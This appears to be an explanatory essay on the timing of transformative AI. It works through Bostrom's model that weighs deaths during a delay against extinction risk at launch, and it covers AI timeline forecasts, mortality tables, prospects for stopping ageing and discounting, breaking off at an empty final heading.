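# Weighing years of life before and after transformative AI when deciding whether to speed up or delay it

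## The question and the quantities it combines

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change medicine, the economy and humanity's chances of survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Two related terms are often used: AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is roughly a system that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far surpasses them at nearly all of it. Transformative AI might speed up biology and medicine so much that doctors could cure most diseases and halt or reverse ageing. It might also escape human control and kill everyone, and many people take both possibilities seriously.

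Governments and companies can change when transformative AI arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay it. The paper says that states are unlikely to adopt the treaty soon, and it lists the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the treaty's drawbacks. Ordinary policies can also affect the date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the examples of chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Politicians may support such measures for other reasons and still slow AI down.

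Launching transformative AI earlier or later gains some years of life and loses others. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million over a year of delay. An earlier launch might have saved many of those people, though not all. But a year of delay may give researchers time to make the system less likely to kill the other eight billion. The question is which launch date gives people the most years of life, and which people to count.

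### The quantities

For simplicity, Bostrom's model assumes that people deploy transformative AI on a single date, the launch, after which it either succeeds or causes human extinction. He grants that real deployment would probably be gradual, but thinks the main trade-offs would carry over. The time until launch, t, is measured in years from today and is the quantity that policy directly changes.

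Until launch, people keep dying at roughly the present rate. The mortality hazard is the yearly chance of dying, written m0 before launch and m1 after a successful one. The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is constant, meaning it doesn't change with age. At a constant 2.5% a year, a person has about a 78% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the average remaining life is 1 divided by 0.025, or 40 years. Someone who survives those ten years still has 40 left on average. In reality the hazard rises steeply with age, but 40 years is Bostrom's rounded figure for the average remaining life of people now alive, so he sets m0 at 1/40. For m1 he uses 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, held constant.

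Years also differ in how good they are. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life-year, one year of life multiplied by a quality weight. On the usual medical scale, 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead. Ten years with a painful illness at a weight of 0.6 come to six quality-adjusted life-years. Here q0 is the weight for a year before launch and q1 the weight for a year after a successful one. q1 can exceed 1 if life after launch would be better than life in full health is now. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision, because doubling both doubles every total and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

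The risk at launch, p, is the probability that launching on a given date causes human extinction, and p0 is its value if launch happened today. Nobody has measured this risk. *An International Agreement* gives around 10% as a common estimate for extinction from future advances in AI. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, while engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60 or 70%. The higher figure comes from his account of private conversations, so it is better evidence of how far opinions differ than of the true risk.

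"AI risk" often refers to both the chance that AI kills everyone and the chance that humans lose control of it, but p measures only the first. The chance of losing control may be a good deal higher, because a system could escape human control without killing everyone. Bostrom also allows a looser reading of p as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random tenth of humanity give each person the same odds of dying, but they are very different outcomes for anyone who cares whether there will be any people in the next century.

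Waiting helps only if p falls in the meantime. The rate of safety progress, g, is the share of the remaining risk that one year of waiting removes. If p0 is 20% and g is 10%, a launch after one year carries a risk of 18%, after two years 16.2%, and after ten years about 7%. Each year's reduction is smaller than the last because g applies only to the remaining risk. Formulas are simpler with the continuous version of g, r = −ln(1 − g), which makes the risk at time t equal to p0 × e^(−rt). A g of 10% corresponds to an r of about 0.105.

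### The sum

The usual way to compare options with uncertain outcomes is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An operation that has a 90% chance of giving a patient 20 more years, and otherwise kills them immediately, has an expected value of 18 years. If the patient could expect 15 years without it, the operation has the higher expected value. A cautious patient might still refuse. Expected value gives no extra weight to certainty, so someone who prefers certainty has to include that preference in the values they assign to the outcomes.

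Applied to the launch of transformative AI, the general sum has two parts. The first is the value of the years people live before launch. To this one adds the value of the years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of being alive at launch and by the chance that the launch succeeds. With constant hazards the total is:

V(t) = q0 × (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p) × q1 / m1

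Here e^(−m0·t) is the chance of being alive at time t, and 1/m1 is the life expectancy of those who survive the transition. Bostrom writes the sum for life-years without weighting them by quality.

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities combine. Let m0 be 1/40, as before. Suppose that a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy to a modest 200 years, that quality of life is the same before and after, that p0 is 20%, and that each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

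| Launch date | Expected years before launch | Chance of being alive at launch | Chance of success | Expected years after launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 100% | 80% | 160 | 160 |
| In 3 years | 2.9 | 92.8% | 85.4% | 158.5 | 161.4 |
| In 10 years | 8.8 | 77.9% | 93.0% | 144.9 | 153.7 |
| Never | 40 | – | – | 0 | 40 |

Waiting three years gives a slightly higher total than launching immediately. By year ten the launch is much safer, but more than a fifth of the people who might have gained from it have died, and the total has dropped. All three launch dates give a far higher total than never launching.

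The break-even risk is the risk at launch at which launching and never launching have equal expected value. Above it, never launching is the better option. For a launch today, it is the p that solves (1 − p) × 200 = 40, which is 80%. This figure compares launching only with never launching. As the table shows, a risk well below break-even can still make launching today worse than launching three years later.

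The sum also depends on the discount rate, ρ, which is the yearly rate at which later life-years count for less simply because they are later. At 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. ρ excludes the chance of dying in the meantime because m0 and m1 already include it, so raising ρ to allow for mortality would count the same deaths twice.

Background extinction risk, s, is the yearly chance that something other than transformative AI, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity while the world waits. For one person, such a catastrophe is another possible cause of death, so its risk could be included in m0. It has its own symbol because extinction would also end humanity's future. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models launch timing by comparing this risk, which accumulates during the wait, with the one-off risk of the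 launch.

### Roulette or surgery

People who oppose a fast launch often compare it to Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy wrote of a revolver "with a live round in almost every chamber" and called for an immediate pause because they saw no hurry to develop superintelligence. In February 2026, Russell accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth, according to The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

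Bostrom rejects the comparison and instead offers that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up and increases over time. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. The patient could also wait in case a more skilful surgeon becomes available, but might have a fatal heart attack first. In the sum, the daily risk corresponds to m0, the risk of dying in surgery to p, the hope of a better surgeon to r, and the longer, healthier life afterwards to m1 and q1.

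The two analogies differ most in what happens to someone who declines. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette keeps all the life they had before, whereas a heart patient who refuses surgery dies of heart disease. Comparing the launch to roulette therefore assumes that waiting is safe, or nearly so, while the surgery comparison assumes that our present situation is fatal. For individuals, Bostrom is right that it is, since everyone now alive will die, most within several decades, unless something changes.

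But much of the apparent disagreement about analogies is a disagreement about the values of p and g. Hunt and Yampolskiy also believe that the problem of controlling a self-improving superintelligence has no solution, so they put p close to 1 and g close to zero. A patient offered an operation with those odds should refuse it, however ill they are. In Bostrom's own model, too, the best policy is never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and there is no safety progress.

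Russell makes a different objection, that private companies are gambling with other people's lives. This would be a fair objection even if the gamble were a good one, just as surgeons ask for consent even when an operation is worth having. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, raises the same objection to Bostrom, who does not discuss consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches. Changing p or m0 does not resolve this objection, because the sum measures how much people stand to gain or lose and has no term for whether they agreed to the bet.

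Another difficulty with the surgery analogy is deciding who the patient is. Ageing is certain to kill each person now alive, but humanity survives because new people replace those who die. If the patient is the human species, it therefore has no terminal disease, only the background risk s, and the operation looks far less urgent.

### Whose years count

The two ways of choosing the patient correspond to what philosophers call the person-affecting view and the total view. On the person-affecting view, a decision matters only for its effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever is decided. On the total view, all welfare counts, including that of people who will exist only if humanity survives. *Population Ethics*, a guide on the site utilitarianism.net, defines the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being.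 Bostrom calls this kind of perspective impersonal. In practice, the person-affecting view covers few people beyond those now alive. As Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste*, almost any decision with large effects changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different children are born. Hardly anyone in the further future would exist under both a fast launch and a slow one.

The choice between the views matters more than most of the numbers because it changes how much is lost in an extinction. On the person-affecting view, both sides of the comparison are measured in the remaining years of about eight billion people, so a large gain in lifespan can outweigh a large risk of death, as it did in the table. On the total view, extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have lived later, possibly an astronomical number of people, while a delay of a few years takes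 away very little of a future that long. Halving m1 or doubling q1 shifts the best date somewhat, but switching views can change the conclusion from "launch soon" to "wait until it is safe" with every other input unchanged.

Bostrom's own work shows the switch. *Astronomical Waste* argued in 2003 that if speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in 2026, works out only the person-affecting half of that argument. Häggström describes the 2026 paper as a shock, coming from someone he knew as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, although the earlier paper had already set out both halves. In a note at the head of the online posting, Bostrom says that he had planned to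 cover the impersonal half too but set it aside for length, and that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other factors as well.

The person-affecting view also differs from what existing people want. Many of them care whether humanity continues after they die, and Häggström says he does. The sum as it stands counts the length and quality of their lives but not this wish.

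The calculation can start with the years people can expect to live before launch, the years they would have afterwards, and the quality of each. Those three are enough to find the break-even risk, both for the average person and for people who differ in age and health. Adding the rate of safety progress makes it possible to compare launch dates instead of only choosing between now and never. The calculation can add future generations once it is clear what people alive today stand to gain or lose. It can then be applied to a proposal such as a two-year slowdown, using actual numbers at every step.

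## Estimating the years before transformative AI arrives

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the calculation has to start from a range of possible dates, with a probability for each. Forecasters disagree about those probabilities, and several sharply revised their estimates in November 2026.

### What the forecasts predict

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast and disastrous AI progress. One milestone its members forecast is the automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, moved his median date for this milestone, the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived,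 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A harder milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

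The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. They concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

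The group then extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, though it gives later dates if the speed-up in May was only 1.2-fold. The similar dates are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the methods use overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the most important part of that evidence, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report. An Anthropic co-founder said that publishing it could have helped competitors.

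Other people who follow AI closely are less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but "not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. *Mother Jones* reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

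In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the kind of evidence behind the short forecasts. Many of them build on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam compares time-horizon curves with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

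Both sides accept part of this criticism. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called time horizons a method with "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. But METR's November estimate rests on well-specified tests, so Naam's objection also applies to it. Naam's data has a gap in the other direction, because it includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. The two sides are therefore partly looking at different companies. On this evidence, an automated researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but a reasonable distribution should also give substantial probability to much later dates.

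### Which event the date refers to

Even a perfect forecast of when an automated coder will arrive would not give the date needed for this calculation. An AI could write all of a company's software while people still chose which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research but still be unable to do a lawyer's or a doctor's job. "General AI" usually refers to that broader ability, though forecasters who use the phrase may have different tests in mind. Zvi lists several other meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

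In the sum, launch is the date when both the risk p is taken and the mortality hazard falls from m0 to m1, but these could happen years apart. An AI that can automate AI research might help to build something uncontrollable within months, whereas a new medicine needs trials, factories and clinics before it lowers anyone's chance of dying. Bostrom makes this point about systems slightly short of AGI, whose medical discoveries would still need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might shorten the process, but probably not to zero. At the present death rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year gap between the danger and the cures.

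The AI Futures forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are a suitable baseline for judging the effects of one. But they are too early as predictions of what will happen, unless governments and companies are certain not to slow AI development substantially.

### From dates to years of life

If launch happens T years from now, the average person lives (1 − e^(−m0·T)) / m0 years before then, which is the first part of the sum. Suppose m0 is Bostrom's 1/40, and someone gives a 60% chance to a launch in two years and a 40% chance to one in 25. These probabilities are invented, but they roughly describe a person who thinks the short forecasts are probably right and expects a long wait if they are wrong.

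| Launch date | Expected years before launch | Chance of being alive at launch |
|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 1.95 | 95.1% |
| In 25 years | 18.6 | 53.5% |
| 60% chance of the first, 40% of the second | 8.6 | 78.5% |

This person's median date is two years away. If they used only the median, they would expect about two more years of life before launch and a 5% chance of dying before it. Averaged over both dates, the figures are 8.6 years and more than 21%. The median doesn't depend on how late the later date is, so if that date were 50 years away instead of 25, the median would stay the same while the average number of years of life before launch would rise to about 12.6.

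Using the mean date, 11.2 years from now, overstates the years of life before launch, giving 9.8 instead of 8.6. Each extra year of waiting adds less than the one before because fewer people are still alive. The risk at launch also depends on the date. The safest method is to calculate the total for each possible date, then average the totals, weighted by probability.

### How many people die during the wait

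Everything in that table depends on a 2.5% annual risk of death. If 2.5% of the world's 8.2 billion people died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths. Bostrom himself counts 62 million, which is 0.76% of the population, so the death rate in his model is more than three times the actual rate.

The two figures measure different things. Bostrom bases the 2.5% on an estimate that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounding. (The true average is probably somewhat higher, since a 30-year-old has already survived childhood and can expect to live past 73.) The 0.76% is the share of people who die this year, which is low because most people are still young or middle-aged and will face a far higher risk of death later. If the annual risk stayed at 0.76%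 for life, the average person would have about 132 years left, so no constant risk can match both today's deaths and people's remaining lifespan.

Counting deaths during a wait properly requires life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. The United Nations publishes the population data for doing this country by country. A simplified model shows the pattern. It assumes that the number of people at each age falls in a straight line from birth to zero at age 100, which gives a median age of 29. It also assumes that the risk of dying doubles with every eight years of age, a common rule of thumb for adults, and scales that risk so that the initial death rate is 0.76% of the population per year. The last column below shows the results of following the people alive today under these assumptions.

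| Time from now | Share dead at a constant 2.5% | Share dead at a constant 0.76% | Share dead if the hazard rises with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 22.1% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| 25 years | 46.5% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

The age-based figures are approximate because the model leaves out the extra deaths of infants, overstates the number of people over 80, and assumes that medicine doesn't improve. But these errors are small compared with the gap between the columns. Over two years, Bostrom's hazard gives about 400 million deaths among people now alive, while the age-based model gives about 125 million. Over 25 years, Bostrom's hazard still gives more than twice as many.

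Individual risks also differ widely from the averages. In this model a 20-year-old has about a 0.4% chance of dying within ten years, a 50-year-old about 6%, and an 80-year-old about 55%. A ten-year delay would barely reduce the 20-year-old's chance of living until transformative AI arrives, but the 80-year-old would probably die before benefiting from it.

Forty remaining years is a reasonable input for choosing between launching now and never launching, and setting m0 at 2.5% causes little error in that choice. The 2.5% matters more for short delays. Waiting is harmful because of m0, so an exaggerated m0 makes the best launch date come out earlier.

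### Longer lives without transformative AI

Mortality before launch could also fall if drugs found with narrower AI systems slow ageing, or if medical researchers find a way to slow it without AI. Fewer people would then die during the wait, and more could benefit from a later, safer launch.

Bostrom tests an extreme version, in which the hazard falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes technically possible. He asks how long people should then pause before launching it. In the results below, AGI becomes possible in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Each column is for a different level of risk if AGI were launched today.

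| Mortality during the pause | Discount rate | Best pause at 20% risk | At 50% risk | At 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1/40 | 3% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |
| Doubles to 1/20 | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom describes the pauses at the 3% discount rate as longer, "but not dramatically so". This is partly because he assumes that safety research progresses very fast for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, fast for another year and more slowly for the five years after that. The answers of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because progress slows at those points, and a different assumption would change them. The lower discount rate makes a large difference only at high risk, where it allows a wait of more than 20 years.

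The best date could change even before a breakthrough in slowing aging arrives. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to be alive in 50 years. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait that long. He thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely life extension without superintelligence is. The paper works through many combinations of risk, safety progress and discounting, but it tests this possibility separately and leaves it out of the main results. DaystarEld argues that those results therefore assume its probability is close to zero, although Bostrom says that such a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably.

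The objection is right about the method, and even a small probability of a medical breakthrough can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary medicine brings the hazard down to 1/1,400 ten years from now. With Bostrom's other numbers, the average remaining life without any launch rises from 40 years to about 146, because it now includes a one-in-ten chance of living more than a thousand years. Never launching is then much less bad than the surgery analogy suggests. The breakthrough would matter much less for a decision about a pause of a year or two, because hardly anyone would benefit from it that soon.

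In his replies to comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but did not estimate how likely that progress was. He said that progress had been slow so far, that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to matter globally, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this last possibility as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible, when medical researchers would have more capable AI. Cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, would also reduce the harm of waiting if it worked. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

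Mortality could also rise. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise around the arrival of AGI is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war, while medical benefits would take years to arrive. In the last row of the table, doubling the hazard shortens the best pause or leaves it unchanged.

### Background extinction risk

The sum also needs a figure for s, the background extinction risk. Bostrom expects this risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, but he doesn't estimate it. The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures are somewhat too broad for s because they cover collapses from which humanity never recovers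 as well as extinction. Spread evenly over the century, 1 in 30 is about 0.034% a year.

There is little evidence behind such numbers. Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is low. If these dangers had carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, our species would have had only about two chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years. There is no such record for engineered pandemics, which became possible only recently and have never come close to killing everyone. Ord's figures are his own judgement, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, this means a range of about 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

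For someone alive today, even the top of that range is small compared with the ordinary risk of dying. Adding 0.034% to the 0.76% of people who die each year raises the total by less than a twentieth, and m0 is much more uncertain than that. Disasters short of extinction also matter to people now alive. Bostrom mentions scenarios in which civilisation collapses or is thrown off course, which could kill billions of people or prevent transformative AI from arriving in the lifetimes of people now alive. A full estimate of m0 would have to include these scenarios too. On the total view, s matters much more than its size suggests.

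## Estimating the years people would live afterwards

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for the average life after a successful launch comes from the death rates of young adults. In rich countries, about 0.05–0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine could keep everyone in that condition for life, the yearly risk would stay at about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). A risk of 0.05% would give 2,000 years, and 0.08% would give 1,250.

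Lifespans would vary widely around that average. Half of all people would die within 970 years, and more than a third would live past 1,400. A 20-year-old would have about a 94% chance of reaching 100. Among Swedes born in 1922, 2.0% of women and 0.5% of men reached that age, according to *Swedish centenarian health* (2025).

Bostrom calls his estimate conservative for two reasons. It leaves out the many deaths unrelated to ageing that superintelligence could prevent, such as those from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. It also leaves out mind uploading, running a person's mind on a computer, where backup copies could protect it. But both reasons concern the deaths that would remain once medicine had stopped ageing, so neither makes it more likely that medicine can stop ageing.

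The estimate also assumes the risk of dying stays low for a very long time. About 93% of the 1,400 years lie more than a century after launch, and nobody can say much about the wars or plagues of that period. If such disasters added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of dying, the average would fall to about 580 years.

Bostrom's low case is 60 years instead of 40, which might apply if medicine never dealt with the underlying processes of ageing. Even those 20 extra years would be hard to gain by curing diseases one at a time. Since the risk of dying doubles with every eight years of age, halving it at every age adds only about eight years to a young adult's life. Cancer causes roughly one death in six, and if that share were the same at every age, curing cancer would add about two years. To add 20 years, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by more than 80%.

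### Whether medicine could stop ageing

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest, but he has also worked as a biologist. He argues that much of the progress in biology follows from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Millions of AI researchers might therefore find such tools ten times as fast. He doubts they could be a hundred times as fast, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some depend on the results of earlier experiments.

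Amodei thinks this progress could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he regards another doubling as "on trend" for a century's worth of progress. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and turtles that live for 200 years.

The trend is weak evidence for this. Much of the earlier gain in life expectancy came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. For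 those born later, the forecast rise is only 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains under the age of five. The slowdown remains substantial even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

Slower gains in life expectancy don't prove that people are close to a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average yearly gains roughly halved, but in the regions with the highest life expectancy, it kept rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. At that pace, 50–100 years of progress would add about 10 to 20 years for men and 6 to 12 for women. This is much closer to Bostrom's low case than to a lifespan of 150.

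Extending lives much further would require a treatment that slows or reverses ageing itself, and we can't predict such a treatment from past death rates. Researchers have had some success in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Researchers have also lengthened animals' lives by clearing out senescent cells, which no longer work properly and inflame the tissue around them. A third method, cellular reprogramming, returns adult cells to an earlier state.

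Human bodies may be much harder to treat. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025) rejects all the prominent proposals for letting people live as long as they like, partly because interfering with ageing could have serious side effects. Cells that are reprogrammed too far can lose their function or form tumours. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122, and *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* (2022) cites an estimate that the body would fail at 120–150 years even under ideal conditions. If that limit held, a 30-year-old could gain decades of life but not a thousand years. However, the estimate is for people whose ageing hasn't been treated, so an effective treatment might raise the limit.

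People might also reach very long lives in stages. Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 could allow most people now alive to reach "escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year, though he adds that this may not be biologically possible. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when Aubrey de Grey's *Escape Velocity* described a debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair thought medicine could lengthen life by only a modest amount, perhaps 30%, and Kass replied that modest successes often lead to much larger ones. De Grey sided with Kass. On a life of 75 years, 30% is about 22 years, so their debate covered roughly the same cases that Bostrom considers. More than 20 years later, nobody has achieved even the 30% gain.

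Escape velocity requires life expectancy gains of about 12 months a year, nearly five times what men in Europe's leading regions have been getting and eight times what women have. A tenfold speed-up in medical progress would be enough if it lasted. But Amodei's forecast covers only the first 5–10 years, when AI could work on the easier diseases. Later gains would depend increasingly on stopping ageing itself.

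### From a discovery to a longer life

A medical discovery can take years to reach patients, as one early AI-designed drug shows. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. It had a candidate drug in early 2021, after about 18 months. In June 2025, more than four years later, it published the results of a 12-week trial. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials are still needed.

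Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. As a rule, a drug with five times the effect needs only a twenty-fifth as many patients. He notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and guesses that an effective drug would need about a year. When he repeated that guess in a later interview, the writer Ruxandra Teslo objected, arguing in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier to progress. Amodei is probably right that very effective drugs need smaller trials, but researchers would still have to recruit patients and manufacturers would still have to build factories.

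If a treatment for ageing had a large effect, testing it in old people would show this quickly rather than after decades. Suppose 4,000 people in their seventies each have a 2% yearly risk of dying, and half of them take a drug that halves that risk. After two years, about 80 people in the untreated group and about 40 in the treated group will have died, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors would still not know what the drug did over 20 years, or whether a healthy 30-year-old should take it. Amodei therefore thinks researchers may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that would show within months whether a treatment is slowing it.

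Medicine also depends on the rest of the economy. More medical research in the 1920s could not have put MRI scanners in every large hospital, because the scanners need liquid helium and no industry could yet supply enough of it. A treatment for ageing may likewise need new materials, machines and factories. An AI that only designed better drugs might do little about ageing unless manufacturing and other technologies advanced too.

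The next table shows the years of life lost to these delays if everyone eventually received treatment that gave them another 1,400 years. It uses the age-based model from the previous section and a population of 8.2 billion. The last column gives the share of deaths at Bostrom's constant hazard for comparison.

| Time from launch to treatment | Share who die first | People who die first | Average years per person | Share who die first at a constant 2.5% |
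|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 1,400 | 0% |
| 5 years | 3.9% | 320 million | 1,350 | 11.8% |
| 10 years | 8.0% | 660 million | 1,300 | 22.1% |
| 20 years | 16.7% | 1.4 billion | 1,180 | 39.3% |

A ten-year lag shortens the average person's life by about 100 years, and most of those who miss out are old. This loss is small compared with the difference between a treatment that stops ageing and one that adds 20 years.

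The lag would also be longer in some places than in others. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years, but he is less confident about this than about the discoveries. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He is encouraged by the eradication of smallpox, and notes that a one-time vaccine is much easier to distribute than a treatment people need for every infection. A treatment for ageing that people had to repeat every few years would be harder to deliver than a one-time vaccine.

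A worldwide average can hide very unequal access. If a tenth of the population had 1,400 years left to live and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, more than four times the baseline. But nine people in ten would have faced the risk of the launch without living any longer.

### How much a distant year counts

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. With a discount rate ρ, a remaining life with a constant hazard of death m is worth 1/(m + ρ) years instead of 1/m. The table below applies this formula to several life expectancies, using the discount rates that Bostrom calls low and medium. The 120-year row represents a 30-year-old who could expect to live to 150.

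| Expected remaining years | Discounted at 1.5% | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| 60 | 31.6 | 21.4 |
| 120 | 42.9 | 26.1 |
| 1,400 | 63.6 | 32.6 |
| Endless | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40, but at a 3% discount rate they are worth only 1.8 times as much. At that rate, the exact length of a very long life hardly matters. An endless life is worth about 2% more than one of 1,400 years, and the disasters that reduced the average from 1,400 years to 580 would lower the discounted value only from 32.6 years to 31.5. Adding 80 years to the original 40 would be worth more than half as much as stopping ageing.

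Discounting, however, increases the share of the gain lost to delays in treatment. At Bostrom's 2.5% hazard, a ten-year lag removes 22% of the undiscounted gain from stopping ageing, but 42% of the gain at a 3% discount rate. The second figure is higher because the extra years also start later and are therefore discounted more.

A discount rate of 3% is high for a whole lifetime, because it makes one year of life now worth about as much as 20 years lived a century from now. Someone who rejects that exchange should use a lower rate, which makes the length of life matter more.

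### Combining the possibilities

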